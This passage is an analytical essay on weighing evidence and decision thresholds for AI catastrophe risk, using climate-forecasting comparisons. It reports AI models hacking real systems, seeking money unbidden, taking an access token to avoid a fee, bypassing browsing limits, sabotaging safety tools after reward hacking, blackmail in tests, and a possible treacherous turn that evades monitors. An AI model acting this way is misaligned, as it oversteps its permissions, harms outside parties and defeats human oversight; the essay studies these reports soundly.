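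Distinguishing between two rates of warming takes longer than distinguishing warming from no warming. The gap between 0.02°C and 0.03°C a year is only 0.9 standard errors after ten years and 2.6 after twenty. For this reason, Fildes and Kourentzes expected noise to obscure the signal in small samples, and said that a fair evaluation might need many forecasts.

### Counting quiet years

Rare disasters happen too seldom for researchers to measure a trend, so people count the years without one. If the risk is p each year, the chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no AI catastrophe has happened. The chance of this would be 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, if the annual risk were 2%, and 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, if it were 20%.

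The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.25 in favour of the lower risk. Someone who had thought the two risk levels equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 69%. Favouring 2% over 20% by 20 to 1 would take 15 quiet years, and favouring 0.1% over 2% as strongly would take about 156.

These figures assume that the risk is the same every year. The argument about AI mostly concerns systems that can outmanoeuvre the people supervising them. If nobody has built such a system yet, sceptics and worried people would both have predicted four quiet years, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argued that the company's models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was judging its own products, but if it was right, a quiet 2025 did not test the argument.

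People can also be unsure when the risk begins. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI already poses a 20% annual risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that only later systems will be dangerous. After four years without a catastrophe, the 10% should fall to about 4%. Those years are evidence against the claim that AI is already dangerous, but they don't reduce the risk expected from later systems.

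### The rule of three

If an event has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians put the 95% upper bound on its probability at about 3 ÷ n. At that probability, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no events in n trials. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded.

By this rule, it takes about 300 quiet years to lower the upper bound on an annual risk to 1%. The rule is inaccurate when there are very few trials. For four quiet years it gives an upper bound of 75%, while the exact bound is 53%, and both rule out very little.

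The rule of three is more useful when there are many trials, but the number of trials can be misleading. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. It had searched 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. For incidents worse than those four, the rule gives an upper bound of one in 160 million transcripts. But only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to warrant a closer look. A model without internet access can't attack an outside company, so one in 3 million is the better bound.

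Even that bound assumes the search found every incident. Anthropic's earlier search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which included one of the four incidents. The bound also applies only to models like those in the transcripts, running under similar conditions.

### Nobody can observe their own extinction

Humanity's record of survival is even more unusual, because only a species that has survived can observe its own record. If 500 inhabited planets each had a 1% chance of extinction per century and another 500 each had a 50% chance, we would expect 495 civilizations on the safer planets and 250 on the more dangerous ones to survive the first century. All 745 would have the same record of no extinctions, despite the difference in risk.

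Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety for people who know of only one inhabited planet. On one view it is no evidence, because every historian sees survival whatever the risk. On the other, because two-thirds of the surviving historians live on safer planets, a historian who started at even odds and didn't know which kind of planet they were on could reasonably lean towards the safer kind. On either view, the record is much weaker evidence than the same number of quiet trials watched from outside.

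This problem affects only disasters that leave no witnesses. If an AI system tried to escape control and failed, or took control and left people alive, someone could record it. Smaller incidents are therefore more informative than humanity's survival so far.

### A theory whose test is always in the future

One objection is that if quiet years prove little and the danger always lies with the next generation of systems, people who warn of catastrophe can never be shown to be wrong. Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong aims would behave well until people could no longer stop it, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a treacherous turn. This idea strengthens the objection, because someone who accepts it can interpret good behaviour as concealment while still counting bad behaviour as confirmation.

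The complaint is correct about anyone who reasons that way. If the appearance of a warning sign would raise someone's estimate, its absence has to lower the estimate, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's example of the sceptic who started at 1%.

But accepting no test except the catastrophe itself would be just as unreasonable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. Fildes and Kourentzes noted a milder version of the problem in climate science, where waiting decades to see whether forecasts come true is little help to anyone setting policy now.

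A theory that predicts a distant outcome can still be tested if its supporters commit to earlier signs. A system planning a treacherous turn would need to tell a test from real use, and would behave differently when it expected nobody to check. Weaker systems should do both clumsily before stronger ones do them well. If models kept getting more capable and researchers with good tools never found either sign, the theory should lose much of its support.

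Fildes and Kourentzes also warned that a scientific community can keep adding assumptions to protect its dominant theory from the evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the treacherous turn in 2014, years before there were well-behaved chatbots, so the idea did not start out as a way to explain away their good behavior. It would become a protective assumption if its supporters made a new excuse each time an expected sign failed to appear.

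### Judging a model by its outputs or by its parts

Fildes and Kourentzes distinguished two ways of checking a model. Black-box validation compares the model's inputs with its outputs, for example by checking emissions and forecast temperatures against the record. White-box validation tests whether each part of the model, such as the part that converts emissions into atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration, matches observations and accepted science.

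They wanted both because a model that matches the past can still fail at carbon dioxide levels nobody has observed. Testing the parts reduces that risk somewhat, because the constants in physical laws should stay the same when the concentration changes.

Even so, they gave priority to outputs. They complained that the IPCC's 2007 report defended climate models mainly by citing the physics of their parts, and argued that a model should guide policy only after it had forecast successfully. That requirement is sensible when outcomes arrive every year, but it would disqualify every forecast of an event that can happen only once, including reassuring ones.

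A mechanism can also give bad results when each of its parts is good, because of how the parts combine. Fildes and Kourentzes describe the climateprediction.net experiment, which varied the uncertain settings of a climate model and doubled its carbon dioxide. The results included extreme responses, and some runs even cooled. Changing several settings together can have a larger effect than the separate changes would suggest.

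### Component evidence for greenhouse warming

Component evidence is evidence for the separate steps of a mechanism. In greenhouse warming, the first step is that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, which the physicist John Tyndall measured in a laboratory in 1859. The next step is that more of this radiation reaches the ground as carbon dioxide builds up, which Daniel Feldman and colleagues tested with instruments in Oklahoma and Alaska in a 2015 study. Between 2000 and 2010, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose by 22 parts per million, and the radiation reaching the ground from it rose by about 0.2 watts per square metre, in line with calculations.

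That measurement tested an argument sceptics have often made, that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbs all the infrared it can, so adding more makes no difference. If they were right, the instruments would have found no increase. Ten years of data were enough to find one, whereas a surface temperature record of the same length could easily have missed the warming.

The cooling of the stratosphere, which Manabe and Wetherald predicted in 1967, is useful for a similar reason. At that height, extra carbon dioxide radiates more heat to space than it absorbs from below. A brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere instead, so the direction of the temperature change is enough to distinguish the two causes, without comparing small differences in size.

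Testing the parts of the warming mechanism doesn't settle how much warming to expect. Doubling carbon dioxide directly causes a little over 1°C of warming. The rest depends on responses such as changes in clouds and water vapour, which Fildes and Kourentzes listed among the processes that modellers still understood poorly. The physics was enough to predict that a no-change forecast would eventually fail, but not by exactly how much.

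Researchers can repeat component tests of AI, which is an advantage over both temperature records and quiet years. A thousand runs are enough to measure a 30% failure rate to within about three percentage points, while the final prediction can be tested at most once. For each result, researchers should ask how likely it would have been if the premise were false.

### More capable systems

The best-supported premise is that developers will build systems more capable than people at work that brings power. Part of the support is METR's estimate that AI is helping to speed up progress at Anthropic. If AI were about to stall, progress should already have slowed as the easy gains ran out, but it has sped up.

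The same result is weaker evidence against a sceptic who expects AI to excel at tasks a computer can grade but to stay poor at deciding what to research. That sceptic would also have predicted both the rapidly rising scores and the failures on open-ended research that other teams have found. An AI system that repeatedly chose fruitful research directions by itself would be evidence against this view.

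Expert opinion doesn't add much here. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. But much of the recent acceleration came after that survey, and only about 10% of the people contacted replied, so the respondents may not represent AI experts as a whole.

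### Unintended aims

There is good evidence that training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper in which researchers trained a model on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

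If training taught models only the specific behaviour it rewarded, this model would only have learned to cheat at coding, so the result is evidence for the premise. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had first given the model information about how to cheat. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading.

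The evidence from blackmail tests is harder to interpret. In earlier experiments, Anthropic put leading models into invented scenarios and found some willing to take part in blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Many people thought this demonstrated instrumental convergence, since a model can't finish its task if it is replaced. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says that newer models no longer show it.

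If that explanation is right, the models were imitating stories, and the tests provide little evidence about whether a capable planner would work out for itself that survival is useful. The tests still revealed an unintended tendency. The disappearance of the behaviour is consistent with imitation, but a model that recognized a well-known test would also pass it.

The hacking incidents that Anthropic assessed in September are better evidence, because they involved real systems. Each exercise required a model to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error left the environment connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security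 company's database. Along the way it wanted an email account, but signing up required a phone number, so it went looking for cryptocurrency to buy one.

That search for money is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts. Nobody had asked the model to get money, and it looked for some because money would help with its task.

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the original runs and editing the evidence it saw. A model that was honestly mistaken should have stopped as it became clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 mostly continued, though it was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its July claim and said it should not have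 relied on the model's account of its own beliefs.

Other results from the same investigation count against the premise. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic found no sign in any incident that a model had goals beyond its assigned task. All the incidents happened while a model was following instructions to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

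There is strong evidence that current models sometimes use harmful means that their developers did not intend, but only weak evidence that they have lasting aims of their own. The argument about catastrophe does not require such aims, because a very capable system that pursued an assigned goal recklessly could also do great harm. But a reckless system should be easier to catch than one with its own aims, because it has no reason to behave well while it is too weak to rebel.

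### Working around restrictions

Whether people can correct such systems in time depends partly on how the systems respond to barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their browsing tool. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The term means that a model that can't complete its task as given works around the restriction when it should stop.

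The case that got the most attention is the weakest evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder and used the police form to say it might have information. Its instructions prohibited several actions, such as creating accounts, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. A model with no tendency to evade restrictions could easily have done the same.

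In a less dramatic but more informative case, Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. This time the barrier was visible. A model without the tendency would have told the researcher that the data cost money and let them decide what to do.

These cases prove that the behaviour happens, but a list of cases isn't enough to calculate how often. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the hacking incidents.

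The record of correction is mixed as well. If people could reliably catch and fix such problems, we would expect quick detection and lasting repairs, but detection was slow. Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip on 18 July, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Pre-release testing also had not revealed how severe the hacking incidents would be. One type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated.

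The repairs look better. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and when it tested its new tools on the cases in the October report, they blocked every one. Its live monitors also reliably caught the behaviour in the hacking incidents. These tests covered problems the company already knew about, so they can't show how many others remain.

None of this tests the hardest part of the premise, that a system might resist correction. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight in the hacking incidents. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which is a small sign of the kind that a theory of treacherous turns should predict. But its answers were inconsistent, and telling observers less falls far short of planned deception.

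### Where AI risk arguments lack tested physics

Tests of the mechanism's parts provide almost no evidence for the premise that the harm would be very large, up to a permanent loss of human control. Today's incidents are small, but they would be small whether or not later systems could cause a catastrophe. Researchers can test pieces of the premise, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but no measurements link such abilities to the loss of a civilization.

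Climate scientists can calculate the change in radiation from a concentration of carbon dioxide, using a formula that has passed tests in laboratories and in the open air. The largest difference in the AI case is that nobody has a formula for predicting a model's aims from a description of its training. Even after examining its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident.

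Tests of AI models are also less trustworthy than tests of carbon dioxide. The gas absorbs the same radiation in a glass tube as it does in the sky, but a model may act differently when it detects a test. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and tried two newer models in it. The models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might hold back in the real world, or the result might show only that they recognized the test.

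Experts disagree about the premises. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% agreed that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own. Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity, since 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. But reading more would not resolve it completely, because no decisive experiment exists.

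The most important relation is between these tendencies and capability. If greater capability makes the tendencies worse, each generation should do worse on the same test unless developers improve their training fast enough to compensate. In the best comparison so far, newer models did better. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one of Anthropic's replications of the incidents, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time in such tests. Anthropic suspects that better training explains the improvement, but it also regards Mythos 5 as an outlier, so part of the drop may only reflect Mythos 5's unusually high rate.

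## Weighing the two when the stakes are unequal

Someone who has studied the evidence and is still unsure whether the mechanistic argument about AI is sound can combine it with the base rate rather than choose one. Forecasters with two imperfect methods often do this.

### Adding a trend to a climate model

Fildes and Kourentzes tested whether adding a simple statistical forecast could improve the Hadley Centre's climate model. In the 16 ten-year forecasts for 1992–2007, the model's standard error was 0.103°C. Adding a linear trend cut it by 18%, to 0.084°C, apparently because the model had not fully captured the recent warming. Adding a no-change forecast cut it by only 4%, which could easily have been chance.

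The 18% improvement is an in-sample result. Fildes and Kourentzes chose the weights using the same 16 forecasts they scored the combination on, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. They admitted this, but they still concluded that the improvement has "major policy implications", which is too strong.

They also drew a doubtful inference about carbon dioxide. They wrote that averaging the climate model equally with a trend implies that temperature is only half as sensitive to carbon dioxide as it is in the model. This treats the trend method as if it estimated that carbon dioxide has no effect. The method doesn't estimate that effect, and carbon dioxide may have caused the trend it extrapolates. Averaging two temperature forecasts is sensible, but a method that includes no causes provides no evidence against any particular cause.

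A base rate for past technologies contains no estimate of what would happen if an AI system could outwit its supervisors. It can still be part of an overall probability, as long as its weight depends on how likely the mechanistic argument is to be wrong.

### The mixture formula

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for adjusting a risk estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. The paper is about reports that call something safe. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

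Their main example is a particle collider in New York. One analysis put the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating exotic matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers pointed out that the analysis had ignored the fact that only survivors can observe a record of survival. The researchers' corrected estimate was even lower, so a flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that the risk was underestimated.

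With AI, the argument in question gives a high probability, so allowing for flaws lowers the estimate. The formula is the same:

p = w × m + (1 − w) × b

Here p is the overall probability of catastrophe and w is the credence that the mechanism is sound, meaning how strongly someone believes it. The probability of catastrophe is m if the mechanism is sound and b if it is not, and the base rate serves as b. Suppose the base rate is 0.01%, the mechanism would give a 10% chance of catastrophe, and someone thinks there is a 5% chance that it is sound:

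p = 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.01% ≈ 0.51%

This is about fifty times the base rate, although the person thinks the mechanism is probably unsound. If the base rate were ten times smaller, p would still be 0.50%.

The formula also shows how much confidence it takes to override a mechanistic argument. To keep p below twice the base rate, w has to be below about 0.1%. People can reasonably be 99.9% sure that a perpetual motion machine won't work, because well-tested physics rules it out, but finding an argument unpersuasive doesn't justify that much confidence.

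### How much evidence the weight requires

Moving from 0.01% to 0.51% by choosing a value for w may seem too easy. Bayes' rule in odds form shows how strong the evidence would have to be. A probability of 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so moving from 0.01% to 10% by evidence alone takes a likelihood ratio of 9,999 ÷ 9, or about 1,100. Moving to 0.51% takes a ratio of about 51.

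If someone's 0.01% was their complete estimate before they heard the argument, it already included the chance that the mechanism was sound. Their credence in the mechanism can't have been higher than 0.1%, because 0.1% times the 10% risk if it is sound already makes 0.01%. To raise that credence to 5%, they need evidence about fifty times as likely if the mechanism is sound as if it is not. If their 0.01% covered only a world in which the mechanism is unsound, it doesn't limit their credence in the mechanism. They then don't need evidence that strong, but they still need reasons for choosing 5%.

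Using one consideration for both w and b can also distort the result. Suppose someone takes b from Freitas-Groff's class of newly capable species, which gave an average extinction risk of 6.7%. With w still at 5%, the formula gives:

p = 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 6.7% ≈ 6.9%

Mammoths died out because a more capable species arrived, and according to the mechanistic argument, AI could do something similar to people. Someone who thinks that argument is 95% likely to be unsound can't then use the mammoths to estimate the risk if it is unsound. A sceptic makes the opposite mistake by using failed alarms to lower both w and b. That mistake matters much less in this example, because b contributes less than 0.01 of a percentage point.

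### The threshold for action

A 0.51% chance of catastrophe may or may not justify doing something about it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a measure costing C would remove a fraction r of the expected loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L. The measure is worth taking if:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

If the measure costs 1 unit, removes a tenth of the expected loss, and the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. The table uses the same values of m and b as before.

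| Credence in the mechanism (w) | Probability of catastrophe (p) | Expected loss without the measure | Cost plus expected loss with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.11% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.51% | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 20.1 | 19.1 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 50.1 | 46.0 |

The measure breaks even at a credence of about 10% in the mechanism, so it fails at 5% and passes at 20%. People with credences of 20% and 50% disagree a great deal about the mechanism but should agree about the measure.

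If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units instead, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the measure passes even at a credence of 1%. Higher stakes are a reason to act on a smaller probability, but the probabilities in the second column stay the same because the size of a loss is not evidence that it is more likely.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He quotes another philosopher, Heather Douglas, on how institutions already allow for the fact that some errors are worse than others. An emergency room tests many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

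Among measures to reduce AI risk, requiring companies to report dangerous incidents is like the extra heart tests, since it has few downsides if the danger isn't real, while banning a technology is closer to a conviction. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. That may be a reasonable bar for taking a danger seriously, but whether a particular measure is justified also depends on its downsides and how much it helps.

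Research can have a much lower threshold than regulation. If a study costs 0.001 units and would remove 1% of the expected loss, it is worth funding when p exceeds 0.001 ÷ (0.01 × 1,000), or 0.01%. This threshold equals the base rate, so even someone who gives the mechanism very little credence has a reason to fund the study.

Price thinks the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would be worse than wrongly taking it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor think it falls on people who want to restrict AI, who must justify their estimates and answer the worry that forecasters systematically overestimate the risk. Price emphasizes L, the size of the loss, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize C, which includes lost freedom, but the threshold depends on both.

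### "No reason for regret"

Green and colleagues wrote that decision makers who had assumed unchanging temperatures "would have had no reason for regret", because the errors would have been so small. The claim covered 1850 to 2007, and it is plausible for much of that period. A government in 1900 that planned for the same climate in 1950 would have been wrong by a few tenths of a degree, and it is hard to name an expensive climate measure that would have served it better.

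Their benchmark for policy was to take no action, "as that is typically the least costly". Taking no action does cost least at the outset, but at the table's 20% credence its expected cost is 20.1 units, against 19.1 with the measure. A decision maker who skipped the measure would still have a 98% chance of seeing no catastrophe and feeling no regret. People who cancel their fire insurance rarely regret it either, because most houses don't burn down. A lack of regret is therefore weak evidence that the decision was right.

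The period also ends too early to judge the more recent decisions. A government that assumed in 1990 that temperatures would not change, and so let emissions grow, affected temperatures long after 2007. It has reason to regret that decision if the resulting damage exceeds the cost of preventing it.

### Pascal's mugging

The threshold approaches zero as the loss grows, so the formula has the awkward consequence that a large enough catastrophe seems to justify precautions no matter how improbable it is.

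*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this problem into a story. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and claims he can use magical powers to repay him. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth one to Pascal, so he hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky coined the problem's name, which refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

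Some critics say that worrying about AI catastrophe makes the same mistake as Pascal's wager, which is to act on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. The usual reply is that the probabilities people give are not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working in AI safety gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50% for human extinction within a decade. People who chose to work on the problem are bound to give higher figures than most, but the paper's point is that none of them relies on a minuscule probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure and protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks.

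This reply is incomplete, because a decision depends on how much a measure would change the risk. In the example with a credence of 20%, the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of 2%, or 1 in 500, which is far more than Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion. But a single person's actions might remove only a billionth of the risk. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint on the grounds that everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's whole future.

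A measure with a tiny effect can still pass if its cost is proportionally small. If a donation costs a billionth as much as the measure and has a billionth of its effect, C ÷ r is the same and so is the threshold. The reasoning becomes suspicious when a measure passes only because someone has assigned a gigantic value to L, as some people do by counting everyone who might ever live. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that on this view preventing extinction would have to be everyone's top priority all the time. If the loss is infinite, every measure with any chance of helping passes, so the formula can't rank them.

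One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with a modest value for L. Ord and colleagues did this for colliders by counting only the 6.5 billion people then alive. For illustration, they set the acceptable limit at 1,000 expected deaths, which requires the chance of destroying the Earth to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even without counting future generations, they concluded that the colliders deserved more study.

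Another reply is that refusing the mugger might also bring a vast reward. Hiller and Hasan (2023) extend Bostrom's story in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, adding a stranger who points out that some other magical being might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's promise, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also argue that the offer itself is a reason to doubt the mugger, since someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet. Yudkowsky did not think imagining rival muggers solved the problem.

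Hiller and Hasan say that for ordinary risks, the chances of harm and benefit do not cancel out. Driving a car might improve the climate through a freak chain of events, but its emissions are more likely to do harm. Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. There is no plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it.

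A mechanism therefore not only raises a probability but also gives a reason to think that one choice is more dangerous than another. Pascal's mugger never gives such a reason, but the argument about AI does, because a system that pursues unintended aims is more dangerous if nobody can correct it. To dispute this argument, critics have to do more than imagine an opposite possibility.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) explores how much it helps Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. The mixture formula similarly allows for mistakes about probability. If a calculation recommends giving money to muggers, that recommendation is some evidence that the calculation is wrong.

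### Many arguments with equal claims

Even without a mugger, the mixture formula can give weak arguments too much influence. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone proposes a model with extremely high stakes and asks for only 1% credence in it. That 1% is enough to make the expected stakes high, no matter how many credible models imply that they are low.

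People often say 1% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". One way to check such numbers is to add them up. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated arguments for catastrophe a 1% chance of being sound, and thinks catastrophe would be 10% likely if a given argument were sound. Each argument then adds about 0.1% to the risk, for a total of nearly 10%. Anyone who finds that total absurd has set the 1% too high.

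*The basic argument for AI safety* says that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. If superintelligence would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 1% chance of superintelligence means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which is below the 1% threshold in the example. A commenter objects that even a 1% chance of superintelligence is too high, because it is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade. But using that base rate means treating all decades alike, and this one differs because AI is already speeding up AI research.

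When several arguments survive this kind of checking, people can compare the expected loss each measure prevents per unit of cost. With a credence of 20%, the AI measure prevents about 2 units of loss for each unit spent. If a measure against pandemics prevents 5, it should get the money first, even if a pandemic would do less damage than an AI catastrophe. The case for a measure is stronger when several arguments support it. For example, protecting AI models from theft could help against both criminals and hostile governments.

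### Precaution has its own costs and risks

The loss a measure causes, C, includes the benefits that people would otherwise have had. If restricting AI delays a medical treatment, the deaths of patients waiting for it count toward C. The people who bear the loss may also differ from those who benefit from the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly, where people and companies that would have used the models must go without them because of a speculative danger.

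A precaution can even cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A rule that slows only careful developers, for instance, could leave a careless one in the lead. If a measure adds a probability q of catastrophe, it is worth taking only when:

p × r × L > C + q × L

With a credence of 20%, the measure's expected benefit is about 2 units and its cost is 1, so it is no longer worth taking if it has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Higher stakes increase the expected harm from that chance as much as they increase the expected benefit, so being cautious means considering the risks of the measure as well as the risks of AI.

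Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but leave the argument for another essay. A commenter asked how they could be so confident if such probabilities are unreliable. The question is fair, because if nobody can estimate p, nobody has a good estimate of q either.

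### Waiting for information

Sometimes the best choice is to wait and learn more. Suppose a test will reveal within a year whether the mechanism is sound, no catastrophe can happen before then, and the measure will work just as well afterwards. People who wait can then avoid buying the measure if the test shows they don't need it. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice.

| Credence in the mechanism | Never act | Act now | Wait for the test |
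| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 20.1 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| 50% | 50.1 | 46.0 | 45.6 |

Waiting is best in every row, but the assumptions favor waiting. If the delay makes the measure less effective, waiting may no longer be best. With a credence of 20% in the mechanism, waiting stops being better than acting now once the delay removes about 40% of the measure's protection. With a credence of 50%, that threshold falls to about 10%, so someone who believes the mechanism more strongly should tolerate less delay.

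Real tests of AI are also much less decisive than this one. A weak test is worth waiting for only if some result would change the decision. Someone with a credence of 5% would reach the break-even point after a result about twice as likely if the mechanism is sound as if it is unsound. Someone at 50% would give up the measure only after a result nine times as likely if the mechanism is unsound as if it is sound. A weak test can therefore be valuable to a mild sceptic but of little use to someone who is already fairly worried.

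Reversible measures give people some protection while they test the mechanism. Suppose the measure costs 0.1 units at first and another 0.9 a year later, but can be cancelled before then if the test shows that the mechanism is unsound. With a credence of 5%, its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.145 units. It prevents an expected loss of about 0.5, so it is worth taking, although the same measure was not worth taking when the whole cost came in advance.

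Both action and inaction can be hard to reverse. Governments may keep a rule long after the reason for it has gone, because organizations have adapted to it. But once a company has published a model that anyone can download, it can't recall the copies. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning that decisions about technology made now may heavily constrain later ones. Delay doesn't always keep options open, because other people's decisions can close them in the meantime.

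### Choosing without reliable probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has estimates good enough for policy. They add that a track record can't show who is right about small probabilities. One forecaster might know the true probability of every event, while another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which is better.

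That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. But there aren't a thousand resolved questions that closely resemble AI catastrophe, so we can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster's 2% should have been 0.02%. The difference matters here because those two estimates fall on opposite sides of the example's 1% threshold.

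However, people who refuse to give a probability still have to decide what to do. Price argues that people have to work with rough, disputed judgments whenever doing nothing is one of the options. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed after the accident put it at about 1 in 100. There had been no large trials to settle the matter, but waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm compared with losing the shuttle and its crew of seven. The case is famous because the warning was right, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

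People often don't need a precise probability. In the main example, they only need to judge whether their credence in the mechanism is above or below about 10%. If they can't judge even that, they can use a rule that doesn't depend on w. The next table adds a drastic measure that costs 50 units and removes 60% of the expected loss. Regret here means how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same situation.

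| Option | Expected total cost if the mechanism is sound | Expected total cost if it is unsound | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Modest measure | 91 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Drastic measure | 90 | 50 | 49.9 |

A rule that minimizes the largest possible regret selects the modest measure. A rule based only on the worst case selects the drastic one, because 90 is slightly less than 91, even though the drastic measure would waste almost 50 units if the mechanism is unsound. The worst-case rule seems far too cautious here.

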